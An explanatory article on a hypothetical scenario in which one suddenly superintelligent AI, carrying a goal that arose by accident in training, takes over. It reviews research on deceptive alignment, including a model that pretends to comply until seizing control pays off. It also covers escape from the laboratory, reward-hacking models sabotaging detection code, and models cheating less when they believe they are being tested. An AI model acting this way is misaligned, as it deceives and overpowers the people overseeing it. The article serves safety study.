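# The inner-misaligned brain-in-a-box scenario: sudden takeover by one AI with a goal its training did not specify

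## The scenario and the classification it belongs to

The inner-misaligned brain-in-a-box scenario is a hypothetical account of how humanity could lose control of its future to a single artificial intelligence (AI). The AI very quickly becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at essentially all intellectual tasks, in a world that has not changed much beforehand. It has a goal that arose by accident while developers were training it for something else, and it uses its new abilities to take control and pursue that goal.

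Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin described the scenario under this name in September 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to get AI systems to do what people want. By then, researchers had proposed many stories of AI takeover, and Clarke and Martin had been confused about how the stories related to one another. So they worked out what each of seven prominent stories assumes. They split one of the seven, the "brain-in-a-box" story, into two versions according to what has gone wrong with the AI's goal. They describe the inner-misaligned version in three short paragraphs.

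They read other people's scenarios and sorted them. They warned that they might have misinterpreted the scenarios and asked for corrections, but none had come by the time of a later note in the post. They ran no experiments and did not estimate how likely this scenario is. They based their view of its importance on a survey of researchers that Clarke had helped to run.

They define AI takeover as a future in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. An outcome can count as takeover even if nobody dies. In the mildest of the seven stories, humans may well survive but lose most of their control.

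### Speed, number and alignment

Clarke and Martin distinguish the seven stories by three questions: whether AI ability jumps suddenly, whether one AI system or many take over, and whether the systems' goals are outer or inner misaligned. The scenario here is fast, unipolar (one system takes over; "multipolar" means many do) and inner misaligned. The other brain-in-a-box story differs only in the last answer: its goal is outer misaligned, so the training objective is at fault. In the story that differs only in the first two answers, many AI systems with accidental goals take over during a slower transition.

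Clarke and Martin call a scenario "fast" if ability jumps "much faster than what we would expect from extrapolating past progress", so they measure speed against the earlier trend rather than in months or years. They count a story in which several systems become superintelligent over several months as fast, because past progress would not have led anyone to expect it. If AI progresses much faster than it did in 2021 but never jumps, they count the story as slow. By this definition, a steep, steady trend is not a brain-in-a-box scenario, even if governments might find it hard to keep up.

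They also list other properties, such as how much competition pushes developers to take risks and when the takeover becomes irreversible. Two of these, agency and generality, are the same in all seven stories. The AI systems are generally capable and highly agentic, which means that they have large-scale goals about the physical world and can carry out long plans without help. A system that only answers questions falls outside the scenario, however good its answers are.

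### Outer and inner misalignment

Developers commonly train an AI system by letting it act, scoring its behaviour with a function called the training objective, and adjusting the system to raise the score. Clarke and Martin distinguish two kinds of misalignment: outer misalignment, where the training objective doesn't match what the developers want, and inner misalignment, where the system learns a goal that differs from the training objective.

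In their usage, a training objective is outer aligned to the extent that it rewards or produces the behaviour people want. A score built from rich human feedback may come fairly close, while "maximise paperclips" captures nothing that anyone values. Outer misalignment means that the objective itself rewards the wrong thing.

The goal a system ends up with is inner aligned to the extent that it matches the training objective, or extends it "correctly" to new situations, and inner misaligned to the extent that it doesn't. Suppose a company trains a system to maximise production. If the system comes to care about production and strips the planet to get more of it, the failure is outer. If it comes to care about gaining influence, because influence kept helping it to produce more, the failure is inner. This inner failure could happen even if the company had written a flawless objective.

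Clarke and Martin use human evolution to give an intuition for why a system might not adopt the objective it was trained on. Natural selection worked like a training process that scored our ancestors on genetic fitness, but it produced people who care about many other things. A couple using contraception, for example, are acting on desires that natural selection produced, but in a way that works against their genetic fitness.

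Clarke and Martin note that the objective in these definitions can be understood in terms of a system's behaviour or its internal workings, and they do not choose between the two. They also accept an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that it is unclear what a "safe" objective function would be.

Clarke and Martin describe the scenario without using two terms common in later discussions of the subject. A "mesa-optimizer" is a trained system that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. "Goal misgeneralization" occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only looked right in training. Clarke and Martin come close to the second idea when they write of subgoals that "generalise to be adversarial to humans". But they never tie the scenario to either mechanism, and evidence about one of them is relevant to the scenario only to the extent that the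 goal would arise that way.

### The story in order

Clarke and Martin introduce the inner-misaligned story as "another version" of the preceding outer-misaligned one and do not repeat the parts the two share. A full account of the sequence therefore has to draw on both descriptions.

| Stage | What happens | Where Clarke and Martin state it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The world is broadly similar to today's | Outer-misaligned version |
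| System | A single, highly agentic AI is at the centre of events | Outer-misaligned version |
| Goal | Some arbitrary objective arises during training, and the system seeks influence | Inner-misaligned version |
| Jump | The system becomes superintelligent, and rapidly | Superintelligence in both; the speed in the outer-misaligned version |
| Point of no return | An intelligence explosion: very rapid growth in ability, driven by AI improving AI | Outer-misaligned version |
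| Takeover | The system can seize a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all opposition | Inner-misaligned version, in a remark about both |

The accidental goal is the only stage unique to this version. Clarke and Martin give two ways it might arise. A subgoal, such as gaining resources, could be useful so consistently in training that the system comes to value it for its own sake. Or an influence-seeking system could arise by chance and do well in training because doing well is a good way to gain influence.

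Neither version depends on the AI misunderstanding people. Clarke and Martin, crediting Ngo, say that an outer-misaligned superintelligence would probably understand very well what humans want but would not care, because it has a different goal. The same is surely true of a system that acquired its goal by accident, so explaining human wishes to it more clearly would not help.

Competition between developers plays only a small part in this scenario. A race might have led the organisation that built the system to skimp on safety, but the takeover could happen without one. In most of the slow scenarios, people go on deploying dangerous systems for years, which requires an explanation such as competition.

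The three paragraphs don't explain how the system gets from being very clever to being in charge, including what it breaks into or builds, or whom it persuades. They are also a little vague about whether the goal forms before or during the jump in the system's abilities. Clarke and Martin write that a superintelligent system "could develop some arbitrary objective that arose during the training process", which fits either case. A system that has the wrong goal while it is still weaker than its overseers must hide it for some time, which gives them some time to notice. If the goal forms during the jump, there may be no such period.

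### Where the name comes from

The phrase is about ten years older than the classification. In June 2011 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI at Jane Street, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes the transcript. Yudkowsky told the audience that he and his colleagues tended to picture a scenario that someone else, whom he did not name, had once called "a brain in a box in a basement". He said he had adopted the phrase because he loved it.

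He pictured a small programming team, much like the teams then trying to build general AI. The team combines some deep new insights of its own with published science, works in its basement for a while and produces an AI that can reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion follows. Hanson, who thought the scenario had a small chance of being right, described it as something very small quickly becoming very big, and said that during that time the thing in the basement "is outcompeting the entire rest of the world".

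The "box" is a computer, and the "brain" is an AI. Later in the debate, Yudkowsky said that the approach he had in mind was not like building a human brain, which he considered a terrible design. The basement stands for how little the project needs. In the typical story, as Byrnes (2025) summarizes it in *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power.

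Writers use the name for different parts of the story. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, borrowed it from Yudkowsky for a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He used it mostly for the run-up, in which there are only narrow AI systems of little consequence for some time and then, over perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that is about as able as a person along most dimensions. Whether that system would then leap to superintelligence was a separate question for him. Earlier writers had discussed that question at length but had mostly treated the run-up as background. In Clarke and Martin's version, the world must still be broadly like today's when the system appears, and the system must then make the leap, so someone who doubts only the first part still rejects their scenario.

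Yudkowsky's basement passage contains nothing about what the AI wants. The phrase describes how power could suddenly become concentrated in one place, and it would apply equally to a benevolent AI. The misaligned goal is a separate assumption that needs its own support.

### What researchers made of it in 2020

Clarke and Martin justified their choice of stories partly by citing *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), by Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. In August 2020 the three wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, roughly one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and to estimate the probability that the cause was each of five scenarios or "other".

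They labelled the brain-in-a-box story "Superintelligence", after the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that most people remember it from. They later thought the label was probably a mistake, since the book describes many scenarios. Respondents gave the brain-in-a-box scenario about 16% on average. A quarter gave it 5% or less, a quarter gave it 20% or more, and at least one gave it 70%.

It is hard to conclude much from that average. Someone with no opinion who spread their belief evenly over six options would give each about 17%. The respondents did have opinions, as 89% of them put 10% or less on at least two of the scenarios, but those opinions conflicted. They were also unsure of their answers. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty one has about a fair die.

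The 16% for the "Superintelligence" scenario is also conditional on an existential catastrophe from AI having occurred. An earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which the blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* summarises, found that people in ordinary technical AI research put the chance of such a catastrophe at around 7%. Someone who accepted both figures would think the scenario about 1% likely.

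Clarke and Martin cite a larger number, 50%, which is the median respondent's total for three scenarios together. These are "Superintelligence" and two slower stories by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, one about AIs that pursue easily measured goals and one about AIs that accidentally learn to seek influence. The average shares of the two slower stories were 18% and 16%, so "Superintelligence", the single-system takeover, accounts for about a third of the total. War, misuse and "other" made up the remainder outside these three scenarios. The options were also not cleanly separated, and one of the survey's authors commented that whether they excluded each other was a particular limitation.

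69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. They worked on AI risk for a living, so general scepticism is an unlikely explanation. But according to the survey report, the drop need not mean that sudden takeover had come to look less plausible in itself. Almost all the rival scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and respondents who came to think that one of those would happen first would have had to lower the probability they gave to other outcomes.

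None of these figures is specific to the inner-misaligned version. The questionnaire described a single AI system "with goals that are hostile to humanity" but did not specify how it acquired them, so a respondent worried about a badly chosen objective would have given the same answer as one worried about an accidental goal. Clarke and Martin suspected that most people who find the brain-in-a-box story plausible are more concerned about the accidental goal, and they named Yudkowsky as an example. They may well be right, but the survey could not test this. The responses also date from more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the same researchers' opinions may have changed a lot since.

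## How training could produce a goal nobody specified

Clarke and Martin suggest two ways the accidental goal could arise. A useful subgoal could become an end in itself, or an influence-seeking system could emerge by chance. Either could happen because developers score a system's behaviour, so two systems that behave the same way get the same score even if only one has the intended goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analysed this problem for trained systems that are themselves optimizers, which it called mesa-optimizers. An optimizer, in the paper's sense, searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training is also an optimizer, because it searches for the network settings that score best. A bottle cap is useful without being an optimizer,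 since it keeps water in a bottle only because a person searched for a shape that would do so. Many trained networks may be like the bottle cap, and in 2019 researchers understood very little about when training produces a network that does its own searching. The brain-in-a-box scenario requires something close to a mesa-optimizer, because its AI makes long plans and carries them out.

### How a means becomes an end

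Hubinger and colleagues describe two robots, both trained to clean floors, that correspond to Clarke and Martin's two origins. One ends up wanting to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It scores well because sweeping cleans the floor, but if it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Like the system that comes to value resources, it has come to value a means of doing its job.

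The other robot wants dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest way to get dust is to vacuum the floor. Later it finds another source, the soil in a potted plant. The robot did its job only because the job got it dust. The influence-seeker gets through training in the same way, by doing its job as a means to influence.

One reason training might produce a robot with either of these goals, rather than the goal of cleaning the floor, is that a stand-in for the real objective can take less computation to pursue. A child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing a toe without working out, as a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to, that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Training might likewise build in goals that usually lead to good scores, which leaves the network more capacity for planning how to reach them. Hubinger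 and colleagues also expected that training, which improves a network in small steps, would tend to make it good at pursuing such stand-ins before it adopted the real objective as its goal, if it ever did. They presented these as informal arguments and said that no complete theory existed.

Resources and influence are good candidates for a stand-in because they help with many tasks. But a system can learn to value them this way only if it can gain them during training. It could gain resources by running simulated businesses for months, but not by practising only algebra.

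### When it pays to comply

If a system pursues the wrong goal during training, its score drops and training changes it. Hubinger and colleagues described one way the goal could survive, which they called deceptive alignment. The system works out what the training objective is and acts as if it shared that objective, so that training does not change its actual goal.

In one example, an agent on a small grid scores well by going to corner A but wants to reach corner B. It will play five rounds, and training can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, training makes it want A instead, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it remains unmodified and can go to B in the last three. The agent therefore reaches B more often if it first pretends to want A.

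This works only under three conditions. The agent's goal must concern what happens after its next modification, or the agent has no reason to protect that goal. The agent must know that training is selecting for something and have some idea what. It must also expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. They thought a goal that extends past modifications would most plausibly come from the training tasks, if some of them required planning across episodes.

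In an example with invented numbers, a system in the takeover story might estimate that trying to seize control now has a 1% chance of success. If it complies instead, it expects a 50% chance that its goal survives training and, if it does, a 90% chance of success later. Complying therefore gives it a 45% chance overall (0.5 × 0.9). As long as those estimates hold, it complies until its present chance exceeds 45%.

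The result depends heavily on how likely the goal is to survive training. If developers could alter hidden goals so reliably that this one had only a 1% chance of surviving, waiting would give the system a 0.9% chance of success, so it would do better to act at once, with a 1% chance. That attempt would almost certainly fail and give developers a warning shot, an accident that reveals the problem before it is too late. A sudden jump in ability makes things worse for developers, because it could raise the system's chance of success from 1% to more than 45% before it had ever misbehaved.

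Hubinger and colleagues note that what Paul Christiano calls "influence-seeking systems" are deceptively aligned mesa-optimizers. Clarke and Martin's influence-seeker, which arises by chance, also fits this description. The system that learned to value resources might fit it too, once it understands its training well enough to see what it would lose by being honest about that goal.

### Early experiments

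The first experiments studied a simpler failure than deception. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralization.

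An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

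The original agent's learned goal is less clear than "run to the right" suggests. One part of the network chose actions, and another estimated how well the game was going. The second part gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is a stretch to say that the network as a whole had one goal.

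Another of their experiments is closer to a subgoal becoming a goal. An agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so almost any key was worth having. When the test instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

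*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports similar failures in other settings. In one game, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no points. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always around, and tested it on 200-step games. In the longer games, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on 100-step games didn't have this problem, because it had met situations without monsters.

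Shah and colleagues had set up the monster game to produce the failure, but they found another case in an existing agent. That agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often by following a companion that knew the order. When they swapped in a companion that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe every penalty it received.

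These are all behaviours, and none involves concealment. A deceptively aligned agent would have noticed the penalties and done what earned reward for as long as that served its own goal. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. By Shah and colleagues' definition, a system can have a misgeneralized goal without representing any goal internally. They also warn that their examples provide little information about how often misgeneralization would happen in practice, because they designed many of them to go wrong.

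### What language models have shown

By 2025, researchers could look for unintended goals in language models that knew a good deal about how training works. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to cheat because cheating earned reward, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

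Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. The change was broad and partly survived an attempt to remove it, which is more than the game experiments had shown. But it looks more like a general tendency to behave badly than a single goal the model pursued across tasks. The cheating itself was a failure of the training objective, so only its spread to other behaviour resembles the inner-misaligned story. The researchers largely prevented that spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting.

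Deceptive alignment also requires a system to think about what training will do to it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports a model doing this in tests that hadn't mentioned training or future models. Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and were reading transcripts of routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. Occasionally the model reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

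In these examples the model seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. The same reasoning could protect a bad goal, but the transcripts don't show that GLM-5.3 has one. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of the model trying to work out how to get reward during training. If so, it could have arisen without any lasting goal to defend.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's conduct depends on whether it thinks it is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong author peralice gave Anthropic's Fable models a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

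Deceptive alignment would predict a drop like the one in Fable 5.2, but so would the more mundane explanation that the model took the line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. In any case, wanting to pass the current task is a short-lived aim, and the takeover scenario requires a goal that would give a system a reason to wait.

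More hopefully, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that good behaviour can spread too. They trained older versions of Claude, the company's language model, to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which the AI itself faced a fictional dilemma, a very different situation from giving advice. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not help in separate audits. This suggests that explaining reasons to a model works better than drilling it. But good behaviour on these tests can't establish what a model would want once it was far more capable.

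Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, training may not instill lasting goals, good or bad, as reliably as developers would like.

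### Counting the goals that fit

Some researchers think that training is likely to produce an unintended goal, even without direct evidence of one. Hubinger and colleagues gave an early version of this reasoning, now known as the counting argument. Suppose that in training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The developers reward light. A system whose goal is light and a system whose goal is button presses will both press the button as often as they can. One can imagine many more goals that lead to the same behaviour. If training is equally likely to produce any of a hundred such goals, and only one is intended, the chance of getting the intended one is 1%.

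The list of possible goals becomes much longer if the system understands its training. It might want something that has nothing to do with lamps, and press the button only because a good score keeps it unmodified. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason to press the button. Shah and colleagues make the same point by imagining two very capable systems, one that does what its designers intended and one that complies because it expects them to shut it down otherwise. The two would behave identically in training.

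Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this reasoning in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). Their main objection is that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize at all, because vastly more of the functions that fit any set of training examples give rubbish answers on other inputs than give sensible ones. But networks do generalize, so training must strongly favour some of the functions that fit over others, and the assumption that all are equally likely is wrong. Belrose and Pope also thought of goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour, and rejected the idea that a network has a slot for a goal that training could fill with almost anything.

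Hubinger replied that they should have counted a network's internal settings, which determine its behaviour, instead of functions. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalize. He thought this version of the argument still pointed towards deception, because so many simple long-term goals would lead a system to comply.

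Another difficulty with using the success of neural networks as reassurance is that this success mostly consists of good performance on new examples that resemble the old ones. The CoinRun agent had that kind of success and still ran past the coin. It could finish levels it had never seen, so it had not merely memorised its training.

Belrose and Pope seem right that counting possible goals can't by itself give a probability. Shah and colleagues had made a similar point two years earlier about their own account, which shows that training could produce either the intended goal or another one, but not which to expect. The probability depends on which goals training favours, and in CoinRun a little variety in training was enough to change that. It is much less clear that variety would help against a deceptively aligned system, which would behave well in every situation it took to be training.

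### Abilities that outrun the goal

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, argued in 2022 that an AI's goal is most likely to fail when failure would be most dangerous. He expects AI research to eventually produce a system whose abilities suddenly extend to almost everything, including physics, bioengineering and human psychology. He expects the methods that had kept the system well behaved to stop working at the same point, for much the same reason. He called this the "sharp left turn".

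Soares's argument rests on a difference between abilities and goals. Bad reasoning leads to failures whatever a system's goal is. A system with false beliefs about bridges, for example, will design bridges that fall down. Pressure towards the same general competence therefore comes from many directions. Soares sees no comparable pressure towards the goals that people prefer, so a system could have entirely accurate beliefs and still have the wrong goal, which becoming more intelligent won't correct.

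One of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows a very small version of the problem. An agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was unskilled, the goals of chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably both required it to get better at chopping. Once it had become good at it, it usually cleared the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. In a version where a cleared forest could not grow back, it could not recover. The two goals came to require different behavior because the agent had become more skilled, not because anyone had changed its surroundings.

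The agent with the trees is at best an analogy for a system that masters physics and psychology. The 2026 experiments don't settle the question either. Kutasov and colleagues found that good behaviour carried over to unfamiliar situations, and Lindsey found that it often didn't, but neither studied a model in the middle of a leap to superintelligence. If Soares is right, testing a system before the leap could be useless even if the system hid nothing, because it might behave as its developers wished until it became able to do things its training had never covered.

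## How one system could go from a laboratory to control of the world

A system with an unwanted goal still has to get out of the laboratory and defeat everyone who would want to stop it. In a follow-up post, with Clarke's help, Martin worked out what has to happen in each of the seven stories for AI to take over.

In the brain-in-a-box stories, a takeover requires few human mistakes. Someone must decide to build the system, and then it must get out of the laboratory. A company might release it to make money, or someone might release it for crime, terrorism or ideology. Otherwise it has to escape or talk its testers into letting it out. Once it is out, it takes over too quickly for anyone to stop it.

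Martin considered a story less plausible if it requires governments and companies to make many wrong choices. By that standard, this story is more plausible because it requires few decisions. But the AI needs far more ability than in the slow stories, where people have usually put it in charge of factories, money and drones before it turns on them. Here it starts with almost nothing and has to defeat opposition that it provokes almost immediately. Martin thought it would probably have to seize existing infrastructure, so persuasion and hacking would matter more than robotics.

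### How large a lead is enough

Martin describes two conflicting intuitions about how far ahead a system must be to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Economic intuition suggests that anyone who tries to take over the world would face resistance from everyone else. To win, a project would need a substantial share of the world's capability on whatever measure matters most, such as economic output, military strength or computing power. A single laboratory could reach that share only if people concentrated extraordinary resources in it, or if its AI suddenly improved much faster than the earlier trend.

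One intuition comes from history, where people have gained enormous power without starting with a large share of the world's resources. In 1920 Adolf Hitler had access to a tiny fraction of those resources. Twenty years later he controlled a significant fraction, and his decisions led to the deaths of more than ten million people. Cyrus the Great, the founder of the Persian Empire, at one point ruled about 45% of humanity. Martin suggested that if a human could do this, taking control of all of humanity might not require vastly more ability.

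These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Hitler needed two decades, millions of supporters and control of a state, and then a coalition with larger economies defeated him, which fits the economic intuition rather well. He was also one of many people who have wanted such power, so his rise is little evidence of how likely any one attempt is to succeed. In Cyrus's case, the population figures are very uncertain. He could also conquer his neighbours one at a time, whereas someone who openly tries to take over the world gives all the remaining opponents a reason to unite.

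The two intuitions conflict less if they apply to different stages. History shows that someone can start with very little, while the economic argument concerns what they need once everyone else is resisting. A system in a laboratory would have to gain enough power to overcome that resistance, either without anyone noticing or too quickly for anyone to respond. The faster its abilities grow, the easier this becomes.

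### What makes growth explosive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave a simple relation for how fast an AI improves:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

How fast an AI system improves depends on optimization power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. Progress can speed up because optimization power rises, recalcitrance falls, or both. An intelligence explosion is possible because the AI can supply the effort itself, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next. But if the easy improvements come first, recalcitrance rises too, and whether progress speeds up depends on which of the two grows faster.

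A toy calculation, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how much depends on this. Let I be the system's ability, starting at 1 and growing at the rate dI/dt = 0.69 × Iᵖ, with time in years. Suppose the AI does all the research, so that optimization power is proportional to I. If recalcitrance stays constant, p is 1, and the factor 0.69 makes ability double every year. The exponent p is below 1 if improvements get harder as the system gets better, and above 1 if they get easier.

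| p | Ability after 1 year | After 2.5 years | After 10 years | Leader's ability relative to a rival three months behind, at 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | about 20 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.6 | about 1,000 | 1.2 times |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 53 | none: diverges after about 2.9 years | 2.6 times |

With p = 1.5, the equation makes ability infinite after about 2.9 years. That can't happen in reality, so some limit the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips or energy, would have to slow growth first. But ability could become very large before then. After one year, ability is between 1.8 and 2.3 in all three cases, so someone watching the early data could easily mistake an explosion for ordinary growth.

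The last column compares the leader with a rival that follows the same path three months behind. With p = 1, the leader is always about 1.2 times as capable as the rival. With p = 0.5, its advantage shrinks towards nothing. With p = 1.5, the ratio grows from 1.3 after one year to more than 12 after 2.8 years. So if growth is explosive enough, a small early lead could put one system far ahead of all the others.

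### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes, whose *Foom & Doom 1* is the most thorough recent defence of the brain-in-a-box picture, expects a jump in capability even if AI does none of the research. He thinks a modest effort will be enough because recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve, will be low.

He does not expect this from language models. He argues that they get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but gives them no clear way to go far beyond what people already know. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns more as the human brain does. The brain is his evidence that a much better learning algorithm exists. Its basic design is simple enough for a rather small genome to specify, yet people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed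 on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex does this, so he thinks a major discovery is still to come.

Byrnes guesses that training such a system to human level would take about as much computing power as one consumer gaming card provides. Most of the work would come early, while the approach still looked irrelevant. He thinks that once the approach began to do impressive things that language models couldn't, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper estimate for how long this stage would last. At the lower end, a single training run could produce both the first impressive results and superintelligence.

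He expects so little further work because a system that doesn't learn by imitation must reach human-level understanding by itself, and whatever got it there should take it further. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, he says, but making it much better than any human took very little more.

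If he is right, developers would probably not deploy the system before it became superintelligent. Computing would be cheap enough that they wouldn't need the revenue, and their engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. The superintelligence would then appear in a world that earlier versions of the system had changed little, as the brain-in-a-box scenario requires.

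Byrnes also thinks such a system could hardly avoid having a decisive strategic advantage. He borrows the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has used yet, such as poorly secured chips or overlooked profitable investments. Paul Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up these opportunities before a dangerous one arrives. Byrnes replies that a much more capable system would find opportunities that weaker ones couldn't see. He argues that even if AI reached superintelligence in three or five steps instead of one, at least one step would be big enough for the new system to overpower everything that came before it.

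That reply works only if the steps are few and large, so it depends on his estimate of how little research remains. He introduces that estimate with "I dunno, maybe". It is also hard to check in advance because, by his own account, the approach would look unimpressive until shortly before the end.

### The case for a gradual takeoff

According to Byrnes, Christiano expects AI to have a large effect on the world well before it becomes superintelligent. His argument is that so many people are looking for very profitable technologies that these rarely arrive as a sudden breakthrough someone could have made many years earlier. Byrnes agrees that such breakthroughs are rare, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples.

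Byrnes expects AI's advantages over people, such as speed, size and the ability to run many copies, to turn a human-level system into a superintelligent one very quickly. Christiano's other argument is that developers could use these advantages earlier, to make up for a system's poorer reasoning, so they wouldn't all arrive at once. In such gradual scenarios, world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles within a single year, which would be hard to miss. Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if something held it back, and he can't see what that would be.

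In a comment on Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that the earliest versions of a new kind of AI would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, but would still be useful to a company with a huge data centre. He therefore expects someone with a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He also estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from skilled human level to strongly superhuman, a good deal more than "very little".

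Another commenter argued that evolution found the brain's algorithm through small changes that each had to be useful, so an AI with only some of the brain's tricks should already be useful too. A third person pointed out that engineers who copy a modern steam engine part by part may get nothing from it until they add the last part, even though its inventors improved it gradually.

Greenblatt gave the extreme version of the story a probability of about 3%. In that version, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s, a type of data-centre chip, takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger, better-resourced group creates powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back for a long period, for example because of government rules. He said his forecast would be slightly higher, out of respect for people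 who find the story more likely.

Clarke and Martin's scenario doesn't require a small computer or a two-week deadline, so Greenblatt's 3% estimate covers too narrow a case. His estimates for a sudden advance worth at least two years of normal AI progress are closer. He thought there was perhaps a 10% chance of one before AI could fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of one at some point before extreme superintelligence. Such an advance would not necessarily lead to takeover.

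He also counted the enormous investment in AI as evidence for a gradual path, because the gradual view had predicted it and the sudden view had not. He gave this evidence a weight of about two to one, which is far from enough to refute the sudden view. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would still give the sudden one a probability of about 33%.

### What the evidence from late 2026 bears on

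AI progress was very fast by late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an update earlier in 2026, compared METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months with growth of about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), found that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and were becoming harder to measure.

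However, this is not yet a fast scenario by Clarke and Martin's definition, because tenfold growth a year had become the trend. Such rapid growth still leaves less time to react to anything that goes wrong.

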